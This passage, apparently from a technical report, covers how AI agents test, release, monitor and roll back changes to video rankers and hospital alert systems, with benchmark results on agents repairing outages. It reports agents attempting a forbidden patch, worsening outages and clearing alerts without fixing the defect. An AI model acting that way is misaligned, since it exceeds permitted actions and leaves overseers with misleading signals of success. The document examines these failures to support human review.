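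**Confirmatory reruns** test each winner again with a fresh random assignment. In the first example, this takes about 10 more tests, one for each winner. About 6.4 real winners and 0.06 false ones would win again, so fewer than 1% of the confirmed changes would be false. In the example with two good changes, the false share falls from 60% to about 5%. As with offline reruns, the second result also gives a fairer estimate of each gain. A rerun can't catch a fault that affects both tests, such as a broken metric.

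The reruns require 10% more tests, but they keep about as many real winners as false-discovery control and remove far more false ones. *When Does Interference Matter?* cites research finding that many short experiments are the best way to find big winners when testing has an opportunity cost. Reruns are compatible with this approach, because a team can use short tests to find candidates and longer reruns to confirm them.

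An agent at Kuaishou's e-commerce business shows why the second step is needed. In *A/B Agent*, Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested five successive strategies from the agent for one or two days each, on 10% of traffic. The last one raised the value of goods sold by 4.829% (95% interval 2.38% to 7.27%), compared with 2.679% (−0.22% to 5.58%) for a strategy that engineers had tuned over 14 days. The difference is 2.15 percentage points, but if the two tests are independent, its interval runs from about −1.6 to 5.9, so the agent's strategy may be no better than the engineers'. A two-day test also can't cover both weekdays and a full weekend.

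### When a gain can outweigh a guardrail

Under YouTube's published prompt, the online agent must keep an unnamed metric from rising by more than 1% when it ranks candidates for live tests. Like any rule in a prompt, this one needs a program to enforce it. Wang and colleagues don't describe one, although engineers review the final metrics. Someone writing the rule as code would also have to decide whether a candidate passes if the metric rises by 0.8% with an interval from 0.5% to 1.1%, because the wording leaves this unclear.

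A guardrail result can look safer than it is. Jiang and colleagues report positive changes in all four guardrail metrics for their final strategy, but every interval includes zero. The interval for sales through live streams runs from −0.43% to +2.05%, so a real loss is possible. Passing a change only if the whole interval excludes losses larger than the acceptable limit is safer. With a limit of 0.1%, for example, watch time would pass because its interval starts at −0.08%, but live-stream sales would not.

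Kuaishou's AgentX uses more flexible guardrails. Each business area has its own metrics and thresholds, and a few others apply across the platform. The system combines several business goals into one score based on users' estimated lifetime value, so a fall in one metric doesn't automatically block a change. Severe damage does block a change, and a person reviews changes that cause moderate damage. Such a change can then go ahead as an exception if its benefit is large enough to "justify the externality", meaning the harm to other parts of the business.

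The best argument for this flexibility is that strict vetoes cause many false alarms. If a test has 20 independent guardrail metrics and each has a 2.5% chance of a false warning, a harmless change has about a 40% chance of triggering at least one. Many useful changes also involve trade-offs. A ranker that shows longer videos will show fewer videos overall, so a veto on any fall in the number shown would block it.

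The objection is that gains can then buy harm. The e-commerce agent uses a formula that makes the price explicit:

$$U = \sum_{j} w_j\,\Delta_j \;-\; \lambda \sum_{k} w_k \max(0, -\Delta_k).$$

After the agent shrinks uncertain results, the first sum adds up the changes in the main metrics and the second adds up the losses in the guardrail metrics. The weights $w$ set each metric's importance, and $\lambda$, which someone chooses before the agent proposes anything, sets how much harm is acceptable. The agent's second strategy raised the value of goods sold by 2.566%, while the four guardrail metrics fell by a total of 1.370 percentage points, mostly in live-stream sales. None of these falls was significant. If every weight is 1 and no result is shrunk, the strategy scores +1.20 when $\lambda = 1$ and −0.17 when $\lambda = 2$.

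A single score also hides the fact that a change may harm some people and benefit others, and it leaves out any harm that doesn't alter users' lifetime value to the company. An agent makes this worse because, given enough tests, it will tend to find changes whose harms the score undervalues, even if nobody intended it to look for them.

At NetEase's offline stage, Zhang and colleagues set a maximum permitted loss for each protected metric. A change that exceeds any of these limits fails, whatever it gains on other metrics. In Kuaishou's tests that cover both of its apps, a guardrail violation on either app prevents a "keep" decision.

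When a warning may be a false alarm, the team can rerun the blocked test instead of accepting the apparent harm in exchange for a gain, since a harmless change has only a 2.5% chance of triggering the same warning again. Real trade-offs need exceptions, but the team should write them down before the test. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) argues that the key to keeping the risk of a wrong decision within its intended limit is to state the decision rule explicitly. An exception that someone grants after seeing a large gain is outside any such rule. It seems reasonable to allow limited trade-offs between watch time and the number of videos shown, but to forbid any that involve a harm such as showing children unsuitable videos.

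### Small groups and slow effects

An average can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a change makes 0.5% of users watch 5% less because it shows them videos they find upsetting. Average watch time falls by only 0.025%, and under the earlier assumption, detecting that drop would take 256 million users per arm. If other users watch slightly more, the average may even rise.

Looking at each group separately helps, but the results are noisier. The confidence interval for a group with a tenth of the users is about three times as wide, and checking 20 groups again raises the risk of false alarms. Before the test, the team should name the few groups that matter most, such as children and new users, and set aside enough traffic to measure them.

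In Kuaishou's test of its first after-watching formula, use per device fell by 0.032% among people aged 18 to 30, and several measures of variety fell slightly. The agent treated these declines as warnings when it redesigned the formula, which was a reasonable use of weak evidence. The published results for the second version report that the user-experience guardrails held steady but give no figure for that age group.

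Some effects also take longer to appear than a test lasts. People may click on a new kind of recommendation because it is unfamiliar, then lose interest a week later. Or they may watch more of a repetitive feed for a month, then stop opening the app. These effects can be measured by keeping a small set of users, called a holdback group, on the old system. The same method was suggested earlier for checking Kuaishou's total gain.

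A holdback group can be much smaller than the arms of an ordinary test because it measures the combined effect of many launches. Detecting Kuaishou's claimed total gain of 0.561% in app time would take about 500,000 users per arm, again assuming the standard deviation equals the mean. Distinguishing that claimed gain from a true gain of 0.4% would take about 6 million. However, some users go without improvements, and the holdback occupies settings that other tests need. *AgentX* lists holdout experiments among the reasons settings were unavailable for the agent's ideas.

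### Whether engagement measures benefit

A perfectly run test can still reward the wrong thing, since most of these companies measure use or spending rather than benefit.

Teams have good reasons to use engagement measures. People can close the app, so if they keep coming back, that is some evidence that they value it. Engagement data also covers nearly everyone, whereas few people answer surveys. If 1% of the users in an arm of 64 million respond, the team has 640,000 answers, and the smallest effect it can detect is ten times larger, in standard deviations, than with watch time. YouTube doesn't rely on watch time alone. Wang and colleagues describe around 100 signals and combinations of signals that engineers might use to approximate long-term satisfaction, including survey responses and whether users return.

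Still, engagement can rise without users benefiting, as may have happened when Kuaishou's first after-watching formula promoted bait. The e-commerce test raises a similar doubt about spending. The agent's fourth strategy increased the value of goods sold by 3.253% and the number of orders by 2.194%. The fifth, which Jiang and colleagues present as the best result, increased the value by 4.829% but orders by only 1.053%, which was not statistically significant. Taken at face value, the fifth strategy got people to spend more per order. They may have found better products, or they may have bought more expensive ones than they needed. Sales figures can't show which happened, but returns and later complaints might.

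Engagement can be the main metric for small changes, because no other metric is precise enough, but it shouldn't be the only check on the agent. Every few months, a team can survey the holdback group and an equal number of other users and ask whether they are glad they spent the time. If the agent's launches have raised watch time and the answers have got worse, the team needs to change the reward definition before the agent runs more tests.

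## Releasing, monitoring and undoing a change

A change that wins its A/B test may behave differently once it reaches all users. A ranker that runs well for a few users can overload its servers at full traffic, and a fault too rare to notice in a test can affect thousands of people. Teams therefore release a change in steps and need to be able to undo each one.

### From switched off to full traffic

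The new code first goes to the live servers with its feature switch off, so the new behaviour can't be the cause of errors that appear right after installation. But the switch controls only the code behind it. If the agent also upgraded a shared library or altered a database table, turning the switch off doesn't undo those changes.

The next step is a shadow run, in which the system sends a copy of each live request to the new version and logs the outputs, while users keep getting the old version's results. The team learns how often the new version fails on real inputs, how long it takes, how many features arrive empty and how much its top-ten lists differ from the current ones. If an agent described its edit as a small adjustment but most of the lists change, an engineer should find out why before users see them. A shadow run can't show how users would react to the new lists.

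The shadow version must be able to write only to its own log. Otherwise it might affect users, for example by sending a notification or marking videos as already shown. Copying every request roughly doubles the computation, so a team may prefer to copy a sample.

If nothing breaks in the canary release that follows, the A/B test can start. A change that wins the test can then go to, say, 5%, 25% and finally 100% of users, with a pause at each step.

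### How many people a fault reaches

Suppose $N$ people use a service each day, with their visits spread evenly. If a share $s$ of them gets a faulty version and the team needs $t$ hours to stop it, the number of people affected is about

$$N \times s \times \frac{t}{24}.$$

The table gives the results for 100 million daily users.

| Time until the fault stops | 1% of traffic | 10% of traffic | All traffic |
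|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7,000 | 70,000 | 700,000 |
| 6 hours | 250,000 | 2.5 million | 25 million |
| 1 day | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |

The formula assumes one visit per person per day. The six-hour figures would be higher in the evening, when more people are watching, and lower at night.

The 1% should be a share of users rather than of requests. If the system picks a version at random for each request, someone who makes 20 requests during those six hours has an 18% chance of getting the faulty version at least once. About 4.5 million people would then encounter the fault instead of 250,000, though most of them only once.

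A small canary also takes longer to reveal a fault. Suppose 1% of requests normally fail and a fault raises this to 1.1%. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting the rise takes about 158,000 requests in each group. If each person makes one request, a 1% canary needs almost four hours to collect that many. In ten minutes it collects about 7,000, enough to detect a rise to about 1.5% but not much less. A team should therefore decide how long a canary must run based on the smallest fault it wants to catch.

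### Signals that stop a release

A program should stop the release when it detects a fault that appears quickly and that no gain could justify. For the video ranker, these faults include more errors, slower responses, empty lists, missing input features and scores that suddenly become nearly identical. The program should compare the canary with an equally large group running the old version at the same time, because load and errors vary during the day. It should also stop the release if measurements stop arriving, since a fault can break the monitoring too.

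Automatic stops cause false alarms, just as guardrail metrics do. With ten independent signals that each have a 1% chance of a false alarm, an agent that releases 100 harmless changes a week would trigger about ten stops. Engineers who have to review every stop may start approving the changes without checking them. Automatically running a second canary after each stop would cut the false alarms that reach engineers to about one a week, but it would also expose a second small group of users to any real fault, so severe faults should go straight to an engineer.

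These stops miss slow harms. Some harms are too small to detect in a 1% canary, which has a million users a day, whereas the earlier example needed 64 million per group to detect a 0.05% change in watch time. Others take weeks to develop or, like the missing new apps in Zinkevich's example, appear only at full scale. If a change promotes bait, watch time may rise, which won't trigger a stop set to respond to a fall.

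It is better to set review dates before launch than to tighten the thresholds, which wouldn't solve this. The reviews could take place, for example, one, four and twelve weeks after launch. It is also better to name in advance the person who will compare the holdback group with everyone else and decide whether the change stays. The team has to keep the old version ready to run until the last review date.

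### Finding the cause among many changes

Agents increase the number of changes that could have caused a fault. Martin Spier, who leads work on ChatGPT's performance at OpenAI, describes such an increase in the company's code changes in *Keeping ChatGPT Fast as AI Development Accelerates*. If agents make 100 changes a week to a live system and a harm takes three days to show, about 43 changes could have caused it. If two changes caused the harm in combination, there are 903 possible pairs. A team that makes five changes a week would have about two changes to check.

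In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran three demonstration applications, including an online shop, with about six faults active at a time on average. In the three applications, 39%, 47% and 76% of alerts were ambiguous, meaning they fitted more than one active fault.

If every change has its own switch, the team can turn off half of the suspected changes, see whether the harm stops, and repeat with the half that contains the cause. Six rounds are enough for 43 changes if only one is the cause. This may take an hour if the error disappears at once, but it takes 18 days if the harm needs three days to fade, and users are harmed for part of that time.

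For slow harms, it is more practical to limit how many changes agents may launch in the same part of the system each week. This slows the agents somewhat, but most of the launches it delays would bring only small gains. A program should also record the time and release of every switch change, so that nobody has to reconstruct the order from the agents' accounts.

### What a rollback has to restore

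A release of a machine-learning system has several parts that depend on each other, and the team must be able to restore them together.

| Part | What can happen if the team doesn't restore it |
|---|---|
| Code | The fault remains |
| Model weights | Old code feeds a model that learned from different inputs |
| Feature definitions | A field keeps its name but has a different meaning |
| Data snapshot | Nobody can retrain the old model or reproduce its results |
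| Configuration | Thresholds and ranking weights don't fit the old model's scores |
| The agent's prompts and memory | The agent proposes the same change again |

Suppose an agent changes one feature, the time a user watched yesterday, from minutes to seconds, and retrains the model. In a simple model that multiplies the feature by a learned weight, someone who watched for 20 minutes gets these contributions to the score:

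| Release | Learned weight | Feature value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.03 | 20 | 0.6 |
| New | 0.0005 | 1,200 | 0.6 |
| After restoring only the code | 0.0005 | 20 | 0.01 |

The new release is slow, so an engineer restores the old code. Response times recover and the rollback looks successful. But the ranker now gives almost no weight to how much people watched, and nothing raises an error. If the ranker trains continuously, it may relearn the right weight over the next few days, but its poor rankings will already be in the logs.

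To prevent this, each release needs one identifier that fixes the version of every part, and the rollback tool should restore every part or not run at all. The team can test this before launch by restoring the previous release in a shadow run and checking that it reproduces its saved scores. Old weights also go out of date, so if a ranker normally trains daily, the team should keep training the previous version until the review dates have passed.

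A rollback tool must keep working when a release fails. Jarmak recommends placing the recovery path outside the "failure domain", meaning everything that one fault can take down. A rollback tool would be inside the failure domain if it read its settings from the configuration service the agent had just broken. She also treats recovery as something to measure, by stopping a system at chosen points and checking what it does next.

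A coding agent that learns from experience can itself be hard to restore to an earlier state. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey by Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), sorts what such an agent retains into assets (memory, skills, tools and context), architecture (the harness and workflow) and the model's parameters. Updates later in this list can affect more decisions and are harder to trace or reverse. An engineer can delete a bad lesson from a text file, but if the team has trained the model on that lesson, they have to return to earlier parameters and lose whatever else the model has learned since.

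An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from a rollback. According to *AgentX*, when an experiment fails, Kuaishou's agents treat its combination of stage, goal and user group as risky in future. If another change caused the damage, the agent will keep avoiding a good idea. Jarmak advises keeping the original record of events unchanged and deriving the agent's memory from it, so that the team can correct the mistake and rebuild the memory.

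### Effects that outlast a rollback

A team can restore switches, weights and configuration exactly if it saved their earlier state. Undoing a destructive migration can lose data. If a release deletes a column, restoring a backup brings the column back but loses whatever users have saved since the backup, unless the team can replay those writes. It is safer to split the migration across releases. The first adds the new column and writes to both, and a much later one deletes the old column, once nobody expects to need it.

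The team cannot recall a message after someone has read it, and sending a correction may confuse people further. Decisions about people are more serious. If a faulty threshold moved students on too early, the tutor can give them the practice they missed. But if a faulty threshold suppressed a sepsis alert, restoring the old one helps future patients, not a patient whose treatment was delayed. The team needs a list of everyone the faulty version affected, which it can produce only if the system stored the release identifier with each decision.

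An interrupted action can do damage too. Suppose an agent crashes after sending 40,000 of 100,000 notifications and before recording any of them. Restarting would send those 40,000 again, while stopping would leave the other 60,000 unsent. Jarmak's solution is to save the intended action under a unique identifier before sending anything. A replacement process retries with the same identifier, and the receiving service returns the earlier result for messages it has already sent. If the service can't do this, someone has to compare the two systems' records.

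When a delay is harmless, the canary can queue its messages for an hour, so that no one receives a message found to be faulty in that time.

### Cleaning contaminated training data

The restored ranker will learn from the faulty one's logs unless someone intervenes. A team can clean the data in six steps.

1. Pause training and save the current weights. A ranker that trains continuously could otherwise absorb the bad data within hours.

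2. Find the affected rows by their release identifier. The times when the switch was on are a poor substitute. For a 1% canary, they would mark 100 times as many rows as necessary.

3. Mark the rows and exclude them from training, but keep the originals. The first estimate of the damage may be wrong.

4. Decide what is wrong with each group of rows. If the system recorded a value in the wrong unit, recompute it from the raw events. If the values are correct but the ranker made bad choices, people's reactions are still real. The team can keep those rows with a lower weight, or use inverse-propensity weights if the system logged its probabilities. It should drop rows that it can't repair or interpret.

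5. Trace everything that used the rows. This includes other models, running totals such as 30-day view counts, A/B tests that were under way at the time, and lessons in the agent's memory. Each needs recomputing or a warning.

6. Retrain from the last weights saved before the fault. Compare the result with those older weights, using data from users who never got the faulty version, and release it through the usual steps.

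Dropping the data from a six-hour fault at full traffic removes only about 3.6% of a week's data. But if the fault happened in the evening, the remaining data will contain too little evening viewing, and the team should give other evenings more weight. After a three-week fault at full traffic, a ranker that trains on the past few days has almost no clean data left. The holdback group may then be the only recent source of clean data, which is another reason to keep one.

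Cleaning the data can't undo changes in people's habits. For example, someone who stopped opening the app because of bad recommendations doesn't produce any new rows.

### Netflix's performance agent

Some agents already use canaries to check their own work. Shah (2026), in *AI Agents for Performance*, describes such an agent at Netflix, where he works on the systems that host machine-learning models. The agent looks for wasteful code by reading a CPU profile, which records where a live server spends its processing time. It then finds the exact version of the code running on that server and writes a faster one. After the usual tests, a canary sends the same traffic to two machines, one running the old code and one the new, for a period such as ten minutes.

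The agent compares processor use, response time and errors. An increase in errors should stop the change even if processor use falls. If the results are good, the agent asks for a review, and an engineer decides whether to accept the change. Shah keeps the review because a faster version can alter business rules that the agent doesn't know about and the tests don't cover.

One program copied an entire growing table every time it added an entry, which took 8.8% of processor time during profiling. That figure covers the whole pattern, so fixing it may save less. The agent proposed a fix in under five minutes, whereas an engineer needs about 20 minutes just to find such hot spots. Another wasteful pattern appeared in seven services, where fixing it could save 0.5% to 4.6% of processor cycles.

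The drawback of this order is that if the canary answers real requests, users depend on code that no person has read. Shah also allows for copied traffic, which avoids this problem. Copied traffic suits this kind of change because a faster version should return the same answers as the old one, so a program can compare them request by request and catch wrong answers that don't raise the error rate.

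*The Autonomous Performance Agent* (Shah, 2026), the announcement of a talk for November, claims that one problem was "caught, fixed, and canary-confirmed" without a ticket, an on-call engineer or a performance engineer. An engineer from the affected service may still have approved the fix, as in the earlier account. Both accounts are Netflix's own, and neither gives the number of fixes that failed a canary or that engineers rejected.

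The method works for performance, since ten minutes of traffic is enough to tell whether a server does the same work with less computing, but it isn't enough to tell whether people are happier with a new ranking.

### How well agents repair outages

Diagnosing a live fault is harder than checking a planned change. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 problems in running test systems, with causes ranging from wrong settings to failing disks. The agent names the cause, then tries to repair the system. Some runs also include short, unrelated disturbances.

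| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Both, with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

The agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause. Some found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it didn't fit the anomaly they were pursuing. Stratus, which is designed for this work, had the best repair rate, and Clark and colleagues attribute this to its ability to undo a failed attempt and try again.

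Depending on the agent and conditions, repairs also succeeded in 22% to 62% of the runs where the diagnosis was wrong. In some of these runs the agent corrected itself while working, and in others it applied a familiar remedy without understanding the cause. An older benchmark, ITBench, gives credit even to a loop that keeps restarting programs, which clears the alert in 8 of the 18 repair problems but leaves the defect in place. The faulty release may therefore still be running after an agent's repair makes an alert disappear.

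Agents did much worse in *SRE-Marathon*, a benchmark that injects about 60 faults in an hour and removes each one after four to twelve minutes. The agent starts work every two minutes and has to sort out the alerts itself. None of the ten methods in the main comparison repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. A set of fixed rules without a language model reached 2.4% and came second overall. The winning method also grouped alerts by fixed rules, and it called its model once per round. It scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for grouping alerts and finding causes.

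Four of the methods made the outage worse when they used Kimi K2.5, leaving users with 24% to 50% more failed or slow requests than when nobody intervened. The same four did better than no intervention when they used GPT-5.6 Luna, so their effect depends heavily on the model.

In one pair of runs, a release pointed to the wrong software image, and the remedy was to roll it back. The winning method did so about three minutes after the fault began. Claude Code also found the right service, but it first tried two useless configuration changes and a forbidden patch. It didn't roll the service back until two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, which was too late to count.

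These conditions are deliberately extreme, and Tian and colleagues used inexpensive models with a budget of less than $8 per run. One agent that fully handled none of the faults in the longer run handled 16.7% in a shorter run with five faults. Stronger models would probably also do better. But the faults in these tests have clear symptoms, and a ranker that has become slightly worse may show no clear symptoms.

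Tian and colleagues cite a study of a large cloud service in which code and configuration bugs caused 39.5% of serious incidents. Undoing recent changes is therefore a sensible first response, and a program can do it faster and more predictably than an agent. The agent can then investigate while users are on the old version.

### Who decides on a rollback

An agent should be free to switch off its own change if the team has tested the off switch, because an unnecessary stop usually wastes only time. But it should not decide that a suspect change can stay or that the system has recovered, because whatever it misunderstood when it wrote the change may mislead it again, as happens when agents test their own code. Under Jarmak's rule, an agent can report that work is ready for checking, but the work counts as complete only when independent evidence confirms it.

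Someone else should make the whole decision, including whether to switch the change off, in these cases:

- The change improves the agent's target but harms something else, so the decision is about which matters more.
- Several recent changes could be the cause, and the agent made one of them.
- The rollback would itself destroy something, such as data that users have saved since a migration.
- The agent's own prompt, memory or permissions may have caused the fault.

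A second agent can collect evidence for that person. It should have read-only access and start from the logs, without the first agent's explanation, so that it doesn't simply adopt the same theory. If nobody is available, as may happen at night, the safest default is to switch the change off if that is reversible, and otherwise to block all further changes by agents until an engineer arrives.

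## Changing clinical prediction and alert systems

No published account describes an LLM coding agent that edits, retrains or tunes a live clinical prediction model or alert without a person approving the change. Hospitals have begun to run agents inside their record systems for other work, and researchers have let agents retrain models and write clinical rules using old data. A team that wants an agent to maintain a sepsis alert therefore has no published example like YouTube's or Kuaishou's to learn from. Treatment also changes the outcomes that the model learns from, and a regulator may have to approve the agent's changes, two problems that a video company mostly avoids.

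### What agents do in hospitals now

In March 2026, Epic announced Agent Factory, a drag-and-drop platform that health systems can use to build their own agents inside the health record (MedCity News, 2026). Advocate Health and ECU Health, among the first to deploy such agents, use them to automate administrative tasks, according to HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026). Agents of this kind use the hospital's software without rewriting it.

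The vendor's own staff already use coding agents. In Anthropic's *Q&A with Seth Hain, SVP of R&D at Epic*, the interviewer mentions that people who aren't developers account for over half of Epic's use of Claude Code. Hain describes a pharmacist at Epic who built a full prototype of new functions for MyChart, the company's patient portal. This is a supplier's interview with its customer, and a prototype doesn't reach patients. Still, agents will probably write some of the code in future releases.

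Hospitals already limit what people can change. Vanderbilt University's medical centre trains doctors as "physician builders", who make alerts, documentation templates and order sets (ready-made menus of tests, drugs and procedures for a condition or operation). The builders can't move their work into the test or live system. An analyst reviews it, files a change request, moves it, tests it again and takes it to a change board. A hospital could restrict a coding agent in the same way by giving it no credentials to move its work into either system. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) allows no more autonomy than this in its scale for medical language models. At the highest level, an agent prepares an action and queues it for a person to sign off.

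### An agent that retrains imaging models

The system in *ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025) comes closest to an agent that maintains clinical models. A master agent directs three others, which train image classifiers, compare their results over time and retrain them. The system retrains a model if any metric is more than 5% lower on new images than on the original test images, which happened with 8 of 18 models. In the worst case, a model for detecting COVID-19 in chest scans recognised 92% of one class of image in the original test but only 17.5% in the new images. Retraining brought the two results within about 2% of each other.

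The test shows that the workflow runs, but it is weak evidence that the agent can handle real change in a hospital. All the images came from public collections, and only one of the five was split by date. The "new" COVID-19 scans were a random portion of the same collection, so the collapse can't have come from new scanners or different patients. The retraining trigger is also crude. With a dozen metrics per model, one will sometimes fall by 5% by chance, and the agent will then retrain a model that was working. Tzanis and Klontzas want a person to approve each update, and acknowledge that the prototype lacks formal change control and version control linked to deployed models.

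Most healthcare agents don't look for such changes. Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, reviewed 49 studies published between October 2023 and June 2025 for drift detection, meaning that the system monitors its data or behaviour for changes and then corrects them. One study partially implemented it, and the other 48 didn't implement it at all. Many of these agents answer medical questions or help with diagnosis, so the finding concerns their own reliability more than their ability to maintain another model, and newer agents may do better. But a hospital that adopts an agent can't assume that it includes monitoring.

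### Clinical rules written by agents

An agent can also write explicit rules, which clinicians can read and check more easily than the weights of a retrained model. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, which produces short checklists. A language model, given summary statistics but no patient records, proposes yes-or-no rules, such as whether a patient's lung function has fallen by at least 15% from its five-year best. A program keeps a rule only if it predicts the outcome well enough and doesn't largely repeat a rule already kept. A second model removes medically implausible rules, and a third picks a few of the rest. Each rule that a patient meets adds one point to the patient's score.

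Across eight prediction tasks on hospital records, AgentScore's checklists had a mean AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.59 for a language model without the program's checks. Ordinary logistic regression scored 0.72, so the checklists' advantage over it is that clinicians can use them by hand. In two further tests on patients from other institutions, the checklists outperformed established scores. Eighteen clinicians compared four of the checklists with ones from a conventional method, and in 81% of comparisons they said they would rather deploy AgentScore's. The researchers had told them to assume that both predicted equally well, and no one used the checklists to treat patients.

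Hospital alerts often depend on smaller calculations, such as an organ-failure score. *CodeClinic* (Ossowski, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can write such calculations for an intensive-care database. Given only the raw tables, the best model answered 53.1% of clinical questions correctly. Its accuracy was 58.4% on questions that could be answered fairly directly from the records and 41.1% on those that required several linked calculations, such as diagnosing sepsis.

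In a second task, models decided every four hours whether to escalate a patient's care. The best model was right at 76.2% of these checks, but it was right at every check in the first 48 hours for only 34.0% of patients. A program that always escalated would have been right at about as many individual checks, because "escalate" was the correct answer at 77% of the checks in the full test set.

Ossowski and colleagues had an agent turn clinical guidelines into Python functions. A second agent tested each function on about 100 labelled examples, and the first revised any that were right 90% of the time or less. The resulting library raised a small model's accuracy from 38.1% to 45.3%. A function that just passes could still be wrong for nearly one patient in ten, and other functions may build on it. Ossowski and colleagues warn that such errors could spread unnoticed into decision support and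 recommend that each hospital validate the functions before clinical use.

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter procedure. The researchers turned treatment guidelines into code with help from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They ran structural audits and example cases, read the code themselves and froze it before the evaluation. In a test on lung cancer, the code chose the same treatment scenario as the clinicians' plans in 79.9% of cases, compared with 59.5% for the best way of prompting a language model to choose from the same patient information. The prompted models were all small, so a leading one might narrow the gap.

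Agreement also depended on the rules' inputs. In a related test, it fell from 67.0% to 24.7% when the rules got a free-text summary and a model's guess at the cancer's stage instead of structured fields. The 79.9% figure is for code that people had already corrected, so it doesn't measure the quality of the coding assistants' drafts. Even so, coded rules are a better approach for a hospital than asking a model to reason through the guideline for each patient, because people can check the code once and the same inputs will always give the same decision.

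### Suggestions for order sets and alerts

Alert rules take a long time to develop because clinicians, who also have patients to see, have to go through several rounds of definitions with developers (Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues, 2026, *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*). Some hospitals have therefore tried using language models for suggestions.

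*Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent System* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes five cooperating agents, built at Vanderbilt, that compare an order set with medical literature and propose changes. During development, the researchers removed one correct drug from each of 45 order sets and added one unrelated drug. The agents detected 41 of the missing drugs and 38 of the unrelated ones. They then made 735 suggestions for 71 unaltered sets. Three doctors rated 96 of these suggestions, and their ratings depended heavily on the question they were asked.

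| Rating by doctors | Share of 96 suggestions |
|---|---|
| Highly accurate | 54% |
| Highly useful | 19% |
| Feasible | 16% |
| Direct impact on care | 12% |

None of the 96 suggestions was a hallucination, so a check for false statements would have passed all of them, including the large majority that the doctors didn't find useful. One of the three doctors then reviewed the remaining 639 suggestions and also found 19% useful. One useful suggestion was to add the blood thinner apixaban to the orders that follow a knee replacement, and the team filed a ticket for that change.

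The agents could review all 1,496 of Vanderbilt's order sets for under $900, at $0.29 to $0.58 each, but they would produce about 15,000 suggestions for doctors to read. Liu and colleagues trained a filter that removed 29% of the suggestions and kept 92% of the useful ones. By these figures, the filter raises the share of useful suggestions only from 19% to about 25%.

In an earlier experiment, ChatGPT suggested improvements to the logic of seven hospital alerts. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* reports that five clinicians rated ChatGPT's 36 suggestions alongside 29 from people. Nine of ChatGPT's suggestions (25%) made the top 20, compared with 38% of the human ones. The clinicians found ChatGPT's suggestions relevant and easy to understand, but rated them low for acceptance. As with the agent at Kuaishou, ChatGPT's advantage was the number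 of its ideas rather than their quality.

### Why patients' outcomes mislead an agent

An agent that maintains a clinical model has to identify the model's errors. Hospital records are a poor guide to these errors, partly because clinicians who act on a correct alert may prevent the outcome it predicted, which makes the alert look like a false alarm.

Suppose a model correctly estimates that 40% of a group of patients will go into septic shock without early treatment. The alert prompts clinicians to treat 80% of the group early, and early treatment prevents half of the cases it reaches. If $r$ is the untreated risk, $a$ the share of patients treated because of the alert and $e$ the share of cases that treatment prevents, the records will show a rate of

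$$r\,(1-ae) = 0.40 \times (1 - 0.8 \times 0.5) = 0.24.$$

An agent that compares predictions with records will conclude that the model overestimates the risk. It retrains the model, which now gives such patients a risk of 24%. If the alert threshold is 30%, the model no longer triggers alerts for them. Clinicians treat fewer of them early, and the rate of shock rises towards 40% again. The new model would beat the old one in any offline test on these records, because it predicts more accurately what happened while the old alert was working.

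The error can also run the other way, because an alert can prompt the antibiotic orders that later count as evidence of sepsis. A hospital can't tell from the outcome alone which effect is larger. It has to store the time of every alert, every clinician's response and every treatment, so that an analyst can separate patients whom the alert affected from those already being treated. Records from a period when the model ran without showing alerts are better still. A hospital could also withhold alerts at random, but it would need ethical approval, and would probably get it only for patients near the threshold, where clinicians are unsure.

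The second problem is that correct labels arrive late, often because a specialist has to read the chart or scan again. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) describes this as prohibitively slow for past cases and reports that radiologists often resist doing it as they work. It also examines whether a group of language models can supply the labels instead. That could speed up monitoring, but an agent that retrains on another model's labels will also learn that model's mistakes, so specialists should still check a random sample of the labels.

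A hospital can monitor the model's outputs while it waits for labels. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) proposes a separate monitor for each hospital that uses a shared model, and tests this in simulation. Its "agents" are monitoring programs, not coding agents. If scores shift at only one hospital, the cause is probably local. But a rise in sepsis scores may mean that a laboratory has changed its units or that sicker patients have arrived. If sicker patients caused the rise, a coding agent that "corrected" it would suppress alerts those patients needed.

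Hospitals also record the same illness differently. If one hospital's coders write "sepsis" where another's write "pneumonia", an agent will find a different rate of sepsis among identical patients. Definitions of sepsis screening and organ failure also vary between institutions, so Ossowski and colleagues argue that an agent needs the local policy as well as the data. If a model seems to perform worse after moving to a new hospital, the only cause may be a difference in definitions.

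### The Epic sepsis model and the choice of threshold

Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the first version of Epic's sepsis model when an independent team published a large test of it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold studied, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases (sensitivity) and raised no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis (specificity).

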